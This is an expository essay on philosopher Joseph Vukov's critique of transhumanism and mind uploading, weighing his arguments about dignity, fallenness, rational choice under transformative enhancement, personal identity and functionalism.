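# Joseph Vukov's Critique of Transhumanism and Mind Uploading

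## Transhumanism, mind uploading and Vukov's writings

Mind uploading is a proposed way of outliving the body. A scanner would record the structure of someone's brain and a computer would run the recording, in the hope that the person would carry on inside the machine. No one has done this to a human being, but philosophers debate it because some of the difficulties do not depend on the engineering. They ask whether the person scanned would survive or the computer would only run someone very like them, and whether anyone should want to survive this way if it were possible. The second question also applies to lesser changes, such as drugs, implants and genetic alterations that might make people cleverer or longer-lived.

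Joseph Vukov, a Catholic philosopher at Loyola University Chicago, thinks that a person cannot be uploaded to a computer and doubts that people would want the result even if it were possible. He also rejects transhumanism, the wider outlook behind the idea of uploading, though he does not object to enhancement as such. He has written a lot about enhancement but very little about uploading.

### Enhancement and transhumanism

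Vukov uses "human enhancement" for anything meant to take people beyond normal, healthy functioning. In the OSV News interview *Moral transhumanism*, he counts morning coffee and his own bird-watching binoculars as enhancements, alongside genetic engineering and new neurotechnologies. Modafinil is a treatment when doctors prescribe it for narcolepsy, but an enhancement when a healthy student takes it to study through the night. In *The Perils of Perfection*, Vukov (2023) cites a research review by Ruairidh Battleday and Anna-Katherine Brem, who found that the drug can marginally improve attention, learning and memory but does little for creativity.

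A definition this broad doesn't settle any moral questions, and Vukov doesn't intend it to. If coffee counts as an enhancement, an objection to gene editing or brain implants needs a reason beyond their being enhancements.

Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing, modest intelligence and death. The Transhumanist Declaration, quoted in The American Scholar's *The End Is Only the Beginning*, calls for overcoming involuntary suffering and humanity's confinement to Earth, but acknowledges that new technologies carry serious risks. On the podcast Thinking Faith (2023), Vukov gave a rougher summary that did not include uploading. He said transhumanists find human existence messy and full of suffering and want to transcend it by living longer, improving memory, raising IQs, becoming more efficient and building technology into their lives.

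Vukov places transhumanists near one end of a range of attitudes to enhancement. They think it is often good, he told OSV News, though not always. At the other end are people he calls modern Luddites, who want everyone to throw away much of modern technology. He also uses the word "transhumanist" broadly. On his account, anyone who buys a device simply because it is new, or tries a supplement in the hope of living longer, is acting on transhumanist values. This makes the attitude easy to recognise in oneself, but it also means that an argument against transhumanism in this broad sense is not by itself an argument against uploading. Someone may take the supplements and think uploading is a fantasy, or think uploading would work and find the prospect dismal.

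Weber (2023), in *Could you move from your biological body to a computer?*, traces mind uploading to the transhumanist movement and describes the basic idea, which is to record how each neuron communicates with the others and use that record to simulate the brain. The obvious attraction is escape from death, but Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, offers another. He argues that people will probably have to give up their biological core altogether to match the speed and capacity of nonbiological systems in the long run.

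### Three forms of uploading

Scanning a brain for mind uploading might destroy it. Technicians would preserve the brain, cut it into very thin slices and image each one, then use the images to work out which neurons connect and how strongly. A computer would run the resulting model. The start-up Nectome has worked on preservation. According to a 2025 guest column in Global Sisters Report, a Catholic publication, the company aims to embalm brains for later scanning, and a spokesperson called the procedure "100 percent fatal". Because the procedure kills the body, a customer could survive only as the upload, if at all.

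A less destructive scanner might copy the brain and leave the original alive. Suppose a woman has her brain scanned on Tuesday morning and then goes to work. On Wednesday the computer starts up, and the upload reports remembering the waiting room. There are now two candidates for being her, and their experiences already differ. Most people would say the woman at work is the one who had the appointment, which makes it hard to see how the upload could save her if she fell ill on Friday.

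Gradual replacement avoids the problem of a second candidate. Surgeons swap one neuron for an artificial part that receives and passes on the same signals, then swap another, until nothing biological remains in the brain. The patient might stay awake and talking throughout, and no single swap looks like a death. Chalmers names this process and scan-and-load as the two ways people might leave biology behind.

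An objection that is decisive against one of these procedures may not apply to another. For instance, the objection that a copy leaves the original behind does not obviously apply to gradual replacement, where the patient never faces a duplicate.

### Minds, individuals and life stories

A person can survive by uploading only if the computer has a mind and that mind is the person's own. These are separate requirements, and different theories are relevant to each.

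Functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by what it does and not by what it is made of, bears on whether the computer would have a mind. A clock, for comparison, is anything that keeps and shows the time, whether it uses a spring, a quartz crystal or a falling weight. Functionalists similarly define pain as whatever state results from bodily damage and makes someone wince, complain and avoid the cause. If they are right, a computer whose internal states had all the same causes and effects would also be in pain, even if it were made of silicon.

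Whether the upload would be the same person is a question of numerical identity, which means being one and the same individual at two times. Two things can be exactly alike without being numerically identical. If a friend borrows a paperback and returns another copy from the same print run, the owner has not got the same book back, even if the copies match down to the misprints. Functionalism alone does not settle whether the upload is the same person, because a functionalist can accept that it thinks and feels and still deny that it is the person who was scanned.

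Philosophers also use the term narrative identity for the continuing life story through which a person understands who they are. Consider a carpenter who recovers from a stroke and finds that he no longer cares about his trade, his friends or the house he was building. He is numerically the same man, but he may feel that the years before the stroke belong to somebody else. Vukov discussed such cases in *Why Narrative Identity Matters* (2017), a reply to Jecker and Ko. They had argued that patients facing certain kinds of brain surgery need more than numerical survival, because it also matters whether their "inner story" continues. Vukov agreed with that conclusion but thought it needed further argument.

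Uploading could separate the two kinds of identity in the opposite way. An upload might remember the person's childhood, keep up old friendships and finish a half-written letter, and so continue the person's story without a break, even if the person had died during the procedure.

### Vukov's work

Vukov earned his doctorate at Fordham University in 2016 with a dissertation on what separates conscious from unconscious mental states. He is now an associate professor of philosophy at Loyola University Chicago and associate director of its Hank Center for the Catholic Intellectual Heritage. He also serves on the AI Research Group for the Vatican's Centre for Digital Culture, according to his Loyola profile page, *Joe Vukov*.

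Most of Vukov's journal articles belong to neuroethics, the study of moral questions that brain science raises. Several concern memory. Drugs may one day blunt the emotional force of traumatic memories, and in a 2022 article he concluded that preferring memory-modifying technologies to the alternatives is rarely rational, because they do a poor job of promoting their users' autonomy. *Rationality and Cognitive Enhancement* (2021) argues that choosing a massive increase in one's mental powers is never rational. With several co-authors, he has also argued that biological interventions cannot reliably make people virtuous. These arguments rely on ideas about autonomy, virtue and rational choice, so readers of any religion or none can follow and dispute them.

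Two other strands of Vukov's academic work come closer to uploading, though neither is about it. In *Personhood and Natural Kinds* (2017), he rejected the view, which goes back to John Locke, that an individual is a person only by having some advanced cognitive capacity. He wanted an account that includes human beings with severe cognitive impairments as persons. He has also written with the philosopher Charles Lassiter about theories that thinking depends on the body and its surroundings as well as the brain, looking for the best account of what mental powers are. This second strand is also secular. According to one article that PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers, lists among his publications, a good theory of mind and culture must be "thoroughly naturalistic".

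Vukov's two most relevant books are for general readers, and both start from Christian belief. In *The Perils of Perfection* (2023), he takes a position between transhumanists and modern Luddites that he calls the fallen dignity view, which holds that all humans have equal intrinsic worth and that all fall short of perfection. He says that the view comes from his Christian outlook, that many non-Christians hold it, and that as a philosopher he owes readers arguments that reach beyond his own religious community. In *Staying Human in an Era of Artificial Intelligence*, Vukov (2024) sets out a Catholic view of human beings as "embodied yet also ensouled", which he says others can adopt too.

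The second offer is harder for an unbeliever to accept. Most people can agree that humans are imperfect and equal in worth without taking a position on God, but someone who does not already believe in souls will want a reason to start.

His journalism is more openly theological. He told OSV News that for Christians, human beings reach perfection only through God's grace, and, following St Ignatius Loyola, he judged the value of a long life by whether the person uses it to praise, reverence and serve God. In an article summarised on America Magazine's *Joseph Vukov* page, he treats assisted-dying laws and the promises of life-extension influencers as forms of the same error, because in both, humans take over a role intended for God. Readers who do not think God has such a role have no reason yet to accept this criticism.

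### What he has said about uploading

PhilArchive lists 34 works by Vukov, and none has "uploading" in its title. The same is true of the more recent list at PhilPeople, which includes a 2025 article on generative AI and a forthcoming one on what it means for a human or a machine to understand the world. His direct remarks on uploading appear mostly in the press.

Vukov's plainest statement is in a Fox News opinion piece, *Why artificial intelligence can't bring the dead back to life* (Vukov, 2023). It criticized HereAfter AI, an app that interviews people about their lives so that relatives can later chat with a virtual version of them. Vukov argued that the virtual version could only be a simulation, because the body is part of who a person is and people are not "disembodied souls or pure spirits" that could be loaded onto a machine. He added that even if uploading loved ones were possible,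 people might not want it, and asked readers to imagine Thanksgiving with several generations of great-grandparents on call.

HereAfter AI, however, does not scan brains. A chatbot built from interviews, letters and text messages imitates how someone talked, whereas an upload is supposed to reproduce the workings of the person's brain. *AI and the Afterlife*, a report from the religious think tank Theos, discusses "griefbots" and mind uploading in separate parts. One of Vukov's arguments applies only to the chatbot. He predicts that grieving families would supply the happy material and leave out the lies and snide remarks, producing a sugary caricature. A complete brain scan would capture the person's faults too. His claim about the body also applies to uploading, because it concerns what a person is, not how good the data are. The Thanksgiving argument applies in part, but it is about what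 the survivors would want, and the person hoping to be uploaded may see things differently.

Vukov made the same point about the body on television, in Fox News' *AI used to 'bring people back from the dead'*. He objected to the assumption that a person is only an abstract intelligence "that could presumably be put into a computer". He contrasted this with the view that people are souls and bodies together, which is traditional in Christianity but not the only alternative.

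Vukov discussed brain preservation more directly in the OSV News interview, where he called Nectome's plan to preserve memories immediately after euthanasia "a kind of warped resurrection". He objected on moral grounds that the process involves killing and that humans are not meant to live forever, which are separate issues from whether the customer would survive.

The introduction to *Staying Human* raises the puzzle about identity using the transporter in *Star Trek*, which takes people apart and reassembles them elsewhere. Vukov asks whether the reassembled version would really be him and, if the machine misfired and made two, which would be the shabby copy. He mentions that philosophers have written a great deal about this and moves on. The title of a later chapter, "The Functionalist's Folly", strongly suggests that he rejects functionalism.

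Since then he has mostly spoken about AI and human nature in general. When The Tablet asked him what separates people from AI, he said, "We are our bodies." The 2025 column in Global Sisters Report quotes him on the ancient gnostics, who regarded the body as a prison and for whom "matter doesn't matter." The column's passages on brain uploading are the columnist's own. In a 2026 Crux interview about Pope Leo XIV's encyclical on artificial intelligence, he said that his concern had grown as AI entered the workforce.

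In these remarks, Vukov does not distinguish a scan that destroys the brain from one that spares it, and he does not mention gradual replacement.

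## Vukov's case against transhumanist enhancement

Vukov thinks that transhumanists and modern Luddites both go too far, but he criticizes the Luddites less harshly. In the introduction to *The Perils of Perfection*, he says that transhumanists, by calling on people to become more and better, neglect the dignity people have as they are. He credits the Luddites with spotting several of transhumanism's problems and faults them mainly for a standard that is hard to follow consistently. Someone who gives up a smartphone but keeps her glasses and washing machine has to explain why she rejects only the phone.

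Under the fallen dignity view, his middle course, people's equal worth is a reason not to rank lives by intelligence or length, and human imperfection is a reason not to try to perfect them. He told OSV News that together these ideas put "bumpers" on enhancement and give reason to be suspicious of transhumanism in particular.

### Equal worth

The argument from equality, as he gave it in that interview, runs roughly as follows:

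1. All human beings have equal worth, because their worth rests on an intrinsic dignity and not on any feature they possess.
2. Transhumanism depends on the idea that a smarter, longer or more efficient life is more valuable than a less intelligent, shorter or less efficient one.
3. If worth does not rest on features, then having more of some feature cannot make a life more valuable.
4. So the idea on which transhumanism depends is false.

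Vukov leaves the third premise unstated, and it is the doubtful one. "More valuable" can mean that a person counts for more, or that a life goes better for the person living it. An eye surgeon who removes a cataract believes that seeing will make her patient better off without believing that he was worth less before the operation. A transhumanist can likewise value better memory or a longer lifespan without ranking people by them.

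Nick Bostrom, a philosopher and leading defender of transhumanism, made a similar distinction in "In Defense of Posthuman Dignity" (2005). He separated dignity as a moral status, which entitles its holder to basic respect, from dignity as a quality, a worthiness that people have in different degrees. An enhancement could raise or lower the quality without changing the status. An article in The New Atlantis criticises Bostrom's treatment of dignity for lacking nuance but grants, as an "anodyne observation", that a given enhancement may or may not increase dignity.

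Vukov accepts much of this. He wrote an essay for America Magazine about Bryan Johnson, a Silicon Valley millionaire who takes more than 100 supplements a day and wears a T-shirt reading "Don't Die". In it, he says there is something good about eating well or tracking one's steps, and that he could learn from Johnson about sleep. He objects to the assumption that reaching such goals gives a life its value. He writes that they should contribute "to a life that is already intrinsically valuable".

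After that concession, the argument applies only to people who make the further assumption, and people can want to live longer or be cleverer without making it. The definition of transhumanism that Vukov quotes from Bostrom lists longer healthy lives, the end of disease, less needless suffering and greater capacities, but includes nothing about what makes a person matter.

Vukov therefore needs some other link between transhumanist goals and unequal worth, and he looks for it in habits. He argues that juice cleanses, fitness trackers and selfie filters come from and encourage transhumanist ideas about what makes a life valuable, and that anyone who comes to believe that health and good looks give life its value will also believe that a life without them has none. He thinks this helps explain the growing acceptance of assisted dying, but he offers no surveys or comparisons to support this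 causal claim. He also says that talk of "death with dignity" reduces dignity to self-determination, which provides a rival explanation, since someone can want to choose when they die without believing that sick people are worth less.

The equality argument is stronger against anyone who ties moral standing to intelligence. In a 2024 column for Fox News, written after Neuralink's first human brain implant, Vukov said there was "something obscene" about assuming that moral worth rises with IQ, because people with lower IQs would then be morally inferior. A transhumanist who expects enhanced people to count for more morally than the rest of us cannot easily answer this objection.

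Vukov's positive claim in the America essay, that human lives matter because they are human, raises its own difficulty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Enhancement* distinguishes two things people might fear losing: membership of the species and standing as a subject with rights and duties. If that standing depends on species membership, a person altered so much that she no longer clearly counted as human might lose her claim to respect, which seems wrong. Bostrom avoids this result by allowing that both humans and posthumans can have dignity.

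### Fallenness and perfection

Vukov's second argument is about hubris:

1. Human beings fall short of perfection and cannot reach it by their own power.
2. The belief that they can reach it, or something like it, often motivates transhumanists, at least in part.
3. It is hubris to pursue what lies beyond one's power as though it lay within it.
4. So transhumanism is often an exercise in hubris.

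Most nonbelievers could accept the first premise without Vukov's appeal to grace. The second is more open to dispute. Bostrom and Savulescu begin *Human Enhancement Ethics* by asking whether we are good enough and, if not, how we may improve ourselves, and they mention study and training before biomedicine. Improvement comes in degrees, and a teacher who takes a pill to remember her pupils' names is not trying to become perfect. She would not be guilty of hubris even if the pill worked very well.

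Vukov acknowledged to OSV News that things get "a little messy" at this point, because there is nothing wrong with trying to better oneself and because acting creatively within nature is part of being human. His position is therefore milder than the religious model described in The Philosopher, in which fallen humans cannot enhance themselves and must wait for the hereafter to be enhanced. He objects to people who exaggerate their own role in creation and try to take over God's.

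A secular reader might keep a weaker version of the argument, that flawed people will design the enhancements, sell them and decide who gets them. In his book, Vukov imagines companies selling data from brain implants to marketers, and a social gap opening between people with implants and people without them. These are good reasons for caution, but they have little to do with perfection. Human failings can also be a reason to pursue enhancement. Some advocates of moral enhancement argue that modern technology has made it easy to do enormous harm, and that people should try to improve themselves because they are not wise or decent enough to have such power.

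### Motives and deep desires

Vukov also worries that people deceive themselves about why they want to be enhanced. He draws on Immanuel Kant's view that people can almost never be sure of their real intentions. For example, a believer might say that she wants a better mind to glorify God when she wants it for her own glory.

Study drugs are a more ordinary case. Vukov's book cites a survey at one small college in which 35.5 percent of students had used them, and a wider survey that found an average of 6.9 percent, with higher rates at more selective colleges. A student at one of those colleges may tell herself that she takes the pills to learn more, when she mainly wants to beat her classmates to an internship. The figures are consistent with that motive, but they only measure how many students take the drugs, not why.

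Self-deception is a reason to examine one's motives before using any enhancement. It is a much weaker objection to enhancement itself, because people who found charities or write books can deceive themselves in the same way. A bad motive also doesn't necessarily make the result bad. For example, a vaccine still works if the scientist who developed it did so to become famous.

Vukov told OSV News that longer lives and more efficient workdays can have their place, but are not "deeply desirable". He contrasts them with serving God, one's family and the most vulnerable, and with prayer and the sacraments. He thinks one of the biggest dangers of transhumanism is that people may arrange their lives around projects they don't really want.

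An obvious objection is that extra years and free time are useful for the things on Vukov's list. A grandmother may want ten more years to see her grandchildren grow up. Vukov can agree with her, because he is criticizing people who pursue a longer life but forget what they wanted it for.

It is less clear what makes something deeply desirable. In his Fox News column about HereAfter AI, Vukov wrote that wanting a dead relative back is natural but doubted that anyone deeply desires never to lose anybody. This sounds like a prediction about what people would want if they thought it through, but some transhumanists have done so and still want to live for centuries. In the OSV interview, "deeply desirable" seems to mean what is truly good for people, whether they want it or not. Transhumanists' preferences would not refute a claim about what is good for people, but defending such a claim requires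 an account of the good life, and the one he gives in the interview is largely religious.

### Living forever

Vukov's main example of enhancement that ignores our humanity is the aim to live forever. He groups several quite different projects under this aim. Besides Nectome, he mentions cryonics companies, which freeze their customers in the hope of thawing them one day. He also mentions Retro Biosciences, which Sam Altman of OpenAI backed with $180 million and which aims only to add ten years to people's lives.

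One of Vukov's reasons for opposing transhumanist enhancement is that mortality is part of fallen human nature, so people are not meant to live forever. This argument assumes that someone designed human beings, because otherwise they were not meant to live to any particular age. Even people who believe in God need a further reason to accept his conclusion, because poor long-distance eyesight is also part of human nature, and Vukov sees nothing wrong with using binoculars to watch birds.

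Christians do not all talk about death in this way. Plough's *The Immortality Machine* presents atheist transhumanists' hatred of death as encouraging, because St Paul calls death "the last enemy to be destroyed". Vukov also hopes for eternal life with God, so his objection must be to people trying to secure endless life for themselves, not to endless life itself. This is the fallenness argument again, which has little bearing on a drug that would let someone live to 95 instead of 85.

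His other reason is that a longer life is not always a better one. Many saints died young, and St Ignatius prayed to be indifferent to whether his life was long or short. The saints are good evidence that a short life can be a good one, but not that the same people would have done worse with another twenty years. Someone who is indifferent to the length of her life also has no reason to turn down extra years.

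### The enhancements he accepts

Vukov told OSV News that "edgier" enhancements than coffee and binoculars can also be legitimate when people have their priorities right, and he gave three possible examples. Doctors might use new genetic techniques to make people more resistant to disease, provided the techniques were themselves morally acceptable. Someone might have ChatGPT write emails to free up time for family. A charity worker might have her IQ raised so she could discover a better system for distributing essential resources.

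In each example, the purpose justifies the enhancement. Suppose the charity worker and a trader who wants to outdo a colleague take the same pill. On Vukov's account, only the charity worker clearly has her priorities in order. This is useful advice for someone deciding whether to take the pill, but less useful to a regulator deciding whether to license it, because a regulator can't inspect every buyer's motives.

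The charity worker's higher IQ would do good because she already wants to help. This fits with Vukov's 2024 Fox News column, where he granted that enhanced people might understand moral matters that escape us, much as we understand matters that escape dogs, but denied that this would make them better people. People can know the right thing to do and lack the will to do it, which Aristotle called *akrasia*. Vukov also cites studies by the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who found that professional ethicists vote about as often as their peers, leave as much rubbish in meeting rooms and are worse at returning library books. The studies cover minor matters, and ethicists differ from other academics more in what they study than in how clever they are, but the findings are some evidence that knowing more about morality does not make people behave better.

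*Why Moral Bioenhancement Cannot Reliably Produce Virtue* (Lebkuecher, Hornewer and colleagues, 2024), which Vukov co-wrote, argues that biomedical treatments can influence moral behaviour but cannot be relied on to make anyone virtuous. The paper works within virtue ethics, which treats a virtue as a stable character trait made up of motives, reasoning and behaviour. Suppose a drug makes a miser give his money away. He might give it to the first person who asks, resent every payment and stop when the prescription runs out. His behaviour would have improved, but he would still lack the motives and judgement of a generous man. People who care only about results may be satisfied with his donations. The word "reliably" also leaves room for a drug that helps someone who is already practising generosity.

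### Why massive enhancement is never a rational choice

Vukov's main secular argument, in *Rationality and Cognitive Enhancement* (Vukov, 2021), is that it is never rational to choose what he calls massive cognitive enhancement for oneself. The argument does not depend on dignity or fallenness. It builds on the philosopher L. A. Paul's work on transformative experiences, which a person cannot assess beforehand and which change what that person values.

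In standard decision theory, a rational chooser gives each possible outcome of an option a value and a probability, multiplies the two, and adds up the results. She then takes the option with the highest total. Paul objects that when an experience is transformative, the chooser cannot assign some of the values, because she doesn't know what the experience will be like and may judge it afterwards by standards she doesn't yet hold.

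Vukov turns this into a dilemma. People must base a decision about massive enhancement either on phenomenal outcomes, meaning what life would be like from the inside, or on non-phenomenal ones, such as income, discoveries and effects on other people. They cannot assess the phenomenal outcomes, because the enhancement is transformative. If they rely only on non-phenomenal outcomes, they leave out something that ought to be at least part of the basis for the choice. He concludes that the choice is not rational either way. Using both kinds of outcome runs into the first problem, since people would still have to assign a value to what the new life would be like.

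Suppose a surgeon offers a hydrologist an implant that would let her do in an afternoon what now takes her team a year. Counting her present life as 0, she assigns a value of 50 to the much better flood model she expects to build. But she can't put a number on what it would be like to have such a mind. It might be thrilling, or she might find her husband's conversation unbearably slow. If that value is *x*, the implant is worth 50 + *x*. She can't work out the total without knowing *x*, and if she leaves *x* out, she ignores what the rest of her life will be like.

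Put this way, the argument has a weakness, because she doesn't need to know *x* exactly. She should accept the implant if *x* is higher than −50, and she might have good reason to think that it is. If the flood model would save thousands of lives, she might value it at 5,000, and then only an appalling inner life would outweigh it. Her decision would still rest partly on what the new life would be like, as Vukov requires, but that would not be the deciding factor. To block this reply, Vukov would have to show that she cannot even estimate how bad that life could get.

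Testimony could help her do that. If ninety-five of a hundred people with the implant were glad of it, she would have learned something important about *x* even if none of them could describe the experience. The first patient would have nobody to ask, but might learn from people who have seen other large changes in a mind. Tubig and Klein, in *Cognitive Enhancement as Transformative Experience*, agree that cognitive enhancement can sometimes be transformative, but they think the testimony of people closely acquainted with dementia may still help in evaluating it. But the implant might have changed the patients' standards along with their abilities, so they could be glad of a life that the hydrologist, as she is now, would hate.

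She might also choose the implant to find out what such a mind is like. Paul allows that it can be rational to choose a transformative experience for the sake of discovery, because a person can value discovery before knowing what she will discover. If Paul is right, "never" is too strong. But curiosity is a better reason for a change that can be undone, and a hydrologist who couldn't have the implant removed would have to live with the result for the rest of her life.

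Vukov's argument also seems to imply that nobody could rationally choose to have a first child, which is Paul's best-known example. People can't know beforehand what it will be like to have their own child, and becoming a parent changes what they care about. If they decided purely on non-phenomenal grounds, such as having someone to take over the farm, they would leave out something that ought to matter.

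Vukov might point out that prospective parents can consult billions of existing parents. But if testimony can make a transformative choice rational, patients could also rely on it once enough people had been enhanced. He might say instead that people have children out of love or a sense of vocation, without comparing outcomes. The hydrologist could likewise say that she feels called to prevent floods.

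Even if the argument succeeds, it doesn't show that she should refuse the implant, because if she can't compare the enhanced life with her present one, she has no better basis for refusing than for accepting. McDonald (2022) does offer a reason to refuse in *The Prudential Rationality of Radical Cognitive Enhancement*. He argues that small enhancements serve people's interests but sufficiently large ones are likely to undermine them, partly by damaging relationships with other people. His argument requires people to foresee a good deal about life after enhancement, which they can't do if Vukov is right.

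Vukov treats choosing for others differently from choosing for oneself. He argues that choosing massive enhancement for others, such as one's children, can be rational or moral, but not both. One possible explanation is that a father who enhances his daughter will not have the new mind himself, so he could rationally decide by its effects on her career. But it would be wrong of him to ignore what her life would be like for her, and once he considers that, he faces the same unknown as the hydrologist. A study by Dinh and colleagues, discussed in a 2020 commentary by Vukov and two co-authors listed on PhilArchive, found that people accept cognitive enhancement more readily for others than for themselves.

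The 2021 argument is about "massive" enhancement, which may resolve its apparent conflict with the charity worker example. Vukov spoke of "bumping" her IQ, and ten extra points would probably leave her with much the same interests and friends. She could predict well enough what that would be like, so the argument would not apply. The two claims also concern different questions, since an enhancement can be morally legitimate without being rational to choose.

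But if many clever people have failed to find a better way of distributing essential resources, a boost of ten points may not be enough for her to find one. The more intelligence she needs, the closer she gets to the kind of enhancement that Vukov says nobody can rationally choose. She could also take ten points, see how she likes them and then take ten more. Each step would be small enough to assess from the one before, and after fifteen steps she would have a massively enhanced mind without making the single large change that the argument rules out.

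## Whether a person could survive as an upload

A person could survive as an upload only if the computer had a mind, that mind was hers, and the upload was a person. The last requirement is separate because something can be conscious without being a person, as a mouse presumably is. Vukov's writing is relevant to all three, though most of it is about other subjects. *Staying Human* and two commentaries are relevant to whether the upload is the same person, and *Personhood and Natural Kinds* to whether it is a person. His remarks about bodies, souls and functionalism are relevant mainly to whether a machine could have a mind like ours.

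### The transporter and the two copies

In *Staying Human*, Vukov asks which of two transporter copies would be him. He assumes that one of them would be, but philosophers have used cases like this to argue that neither would.

Suppose a man called Tom steps into a transporter. The machine takes him apart, and two men step out, one in Lima and one in Oslo. Both have his build, his memories and his plans for the weekend. The argument runs as follows:

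1. Suppose that the man in Lima is Tom and that the man in Oslo is Tom too.
2. If each of them is Tom, then they are the same man as each other.
3. But they are two men. One can catch a cold while the other stays well.
4. So at most one of them is Tom.
5. Both came out of the same process and resemble Tom equally, so nothing makes one of them Tom rather than the other.
6. So neither of them is Tom.
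7. Whether the man in Lima is Tom depends on his own connection to Tom, not on what happened in Oslo.
8. So he would not have been Tom even if the machine had worked properly and nobody had appeared in Oslo.

The same argument applies to uploading, because two computers could run the same scan as easily as one. If neither of two uploads would be the original person, and the existence of the second makes no difference to whether the first is that person, then a single upload would not be that person either. Destroying the brain during the scan leaves one fewer candidate for being the original person, but it gives no more reason to think the upload is that person.

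Some philosophers reject the seventh step and say that a person survives as a copy provided there is only one. In that case, a technician in Oslo could end Tom's existence in Lima without touching him, by pressing a button that makes another copy. David Lewis instead rejected the assumption that there was only one man before the accident. On his view, two people shared Tom's body, as two roads can share a stretch before they fork. This avoids the contradiction, but it means that the number of people in a room today can depend on what a machine does tomorrow. Derek Parfit accepted that identity can fail in such cases but denied that identity is what matters.

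The fifth step is weaker for a transporter that rebuilds people from their original atoms. If only the man in Lima has Tom's atoms, he has the better claim to be Tom, just as a watch is still the same watch after a jeweller takes it apart and reassembles it. This reasoning doesn't apply to an upload, because no atoms pass from the brain to the computer.

The argument would help Vukov with readers who do not share his religion, since none of its steps mentions God or the soul.

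### Continuing someone's story

In his 2017 commentary on narrative identity, Vukov says only that numerical survival is not enough, which is compatible with its being necessary. So even if patients want their "inner story" to continue, an upload that continues it might not give them what they want. Carrying on Tom's story can't be enough to make someone Tom, because the men in Lima and Oslo could both carry it on, and they can't both be Tom.

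An upload's life story might also be false. If an upload reports that it broke an arm at the age of nine, the report is true only if the upload is the person who broke it. If the upload is instead a new being, it never had an arm, and the report is false.

Vukov returned to identity in a 2021 commentary with four co-authors, *Bioenhanced "Virtues" May Threaten Personal Identity*. Fabiano had argued that virtue theory offers the best framework for making moral enhancement safe, partly because it would preserve people's identity. Vukov and his co-authors replied that enhancing someone's virtues may not preserve that person's identity.

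If the danger to a person's survival lies in changes of character, a perfect upload is safer than a pill for patience. Uploading replaces the whole body, but the upload starts with the same virtues and vices as the original. The danger would come later, when someone edited it. A company might lower its customers' tempers to reduce complaints, or an upload might make itself a little more patient after every argument with its daughter. After a few hundred adjustments, the daughter might reasonably doubt that she was still talking to her father, even if she had accepted the upload on its first day.

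### What kind of thing an upload would be

In *Personhood and Natural Kinds*, Vukov replaces Locke's test for personhood, which requires advanced mental capacities, with membership in a natural kind. A natural kind is a category that exists whether or not people find it useful, such as gold or tigers, unlike the category of things that fit in a suitcase. According to PhilArchive, Vukov holds that an individual is a person if and only if they belong to the right kind. A woman with severe dementia therefore counts as a person because she is human, regardless of which abilities she has lost.

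Philosophers use "just in case" to mean "if and only if", so the account excludes some things from personhood as well as including others. An upload is not a human being in the biological sense, because it has no cells and was never born. If it belongs only to kinds that people invented, such as computer programs, then on this account it is not a person, even if it could do the original person's job, quarrel with her sister and beg its operators not to switch it off. This result is uncomfortable for a theory meant to stop people losing their standing because they lack an ability, since the upload would have every ability and still lack standing because of the kind of thing it is.

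A defender could reply that uploads would form a new kind whose ordinary members can reason. Humans need not be the only such kind, since intelligent Martians would presumably be persons too. It also doesn't seem to matter that engineers would make the uploads, since einsteinium is as much a chemical element as gold, even though physicists have to make it. If this reply succeeds, Vukov's account would protect even a damaged upload that could no longer reason.

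Even if an upload belonged to a kind of person, that would not make it the same person as the original. To show that a person could not survive as an upload, Vukov would need the further premise that nothing can change its natural kind and continue to exist. A caterpillar can become a butterfly because both are stages in the life of one species, but a human being who turned into a program would leave the species. Many Aristotelians accept this premise, though someone who thinks a person can outgrow being human, as people outgrow being teenagers, would reject it.

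### Wax fruit, dancers and functionalism

Vukov's rejection of functionalism bears on whether an upload would have a mind at all. In *Staying Human*, he argues that an algorithm has neither a body nor a soul, so any attempt by an AI to replicate human intelligence will remain artificial. On television, he compared a digital copy of a dead relative to wax fruit. He told Fox News that something may look and act like a person we loved and still not be "the real thing".

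Vukov compares uploads to wax fruit. Functionalists can agree that a wax pear isn't a real pear, since it copies only the surface and doesn't ripen or feed anyone. But a complete upload would copy the brain's inner workings, and functionalists think a mind consists in such workings. They would compare the upload to a mechanical heart valve, which looks nothing like the original but does its job and keeps the patient alive. For the wax fruit comparison to count against uploads, Vukov needs a separate reason to think that a mind requires more than the right inner workings.

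*Staying Human* (2025) reports on a lecture Vukov gave at St. John's University in New York. In his view, human intelligence includes embodiment, relationships, an orientation toward truth and a capacity for "willing, choosing, and desiring", none of which he finds in a predictive tool. He was talking about systems such as ChatGPT, and an upload would not start as a tool for predicting text. If a faithful copy of a judge's brain lacked her desire to get things right, the desire would have to depend on something the scan had missed.

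The most obvious thing a brain scan would miss is the body. In a Fox News column about HereAfter AI, Vukov wrote that dancers, athletes and musicians think with their bodies, and that he can't dance because he overthinks it. He argued that putting him on an app would eliminate "what made me me". He is right that trying to follow a tango step by step can ruin it. But a pianist who loses his hands is still alive, even if he has lost much of what mattered to him. "What made me me" can mean what gives someone's life its character or what he cannot exist without, and Vukov's examples support only the first meaning. Engineers might also give the upload a robotic body and let it learn to dance.

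In academic work with Charles Lassiter, Vukov gives a more exact reason to doubt functionalism. They defend causal powers realism, which holds that a thing's powers are real features of it and not just facts about what it would do in various conditions. Sugar dissolves in hot tea, for example, because of a power it has even while it sits in the bowl. A functionalist who defines pain by what it would cause seems to leave such powers out. An upload could therefore match everything a brain would do and still lack the brain's powers. But it might also have them, because the theory does not limit mental powers to living cells.

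In *Lineages and Mental Powers* (2024), Vukov and Lassiter add that a mental power depends partly on its past, or lineage. Suppose a woman learned French from her grandmother, and her upload speaks it equally well. Their abilities match, but the upload never met the grandmother, so perhaps it has a different power. An advocate of uploading could reply that the lineage continues through the scanner, just as a text's lineage continues through a copyist. To use the theory against uploading, Vukov would have to explain why copying breaks the lineage.

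Vukov and Lassiter also offer causal powers realism as a foundation for extended mind theory, the view that a notebook or phone can be part of its owner's mind. If a phone can be part of a mind, then being made of silicon doesn't by itself rule something out. This is still consistent with Vukov's objection to uploading, because a phone may extend a living person's mind without continuing her thinking after she dies.

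### The soul as the form of the body

Vukov's claim that people are embodied and ensouled rests on a much older Catholic view, hylomorphism, which holds that a human being is one substance composed of matter and a soul that is its form. In an interview in Catholic Herald's *Rise of AI is 'evangelical moment' for Catholicism* (2024), he did not use the technical term but quoted the Catechism's description of a human being as "a composite of soul and body". He said that we are "not just bodies", but that the body isn't merely a container for an immaterial soul.

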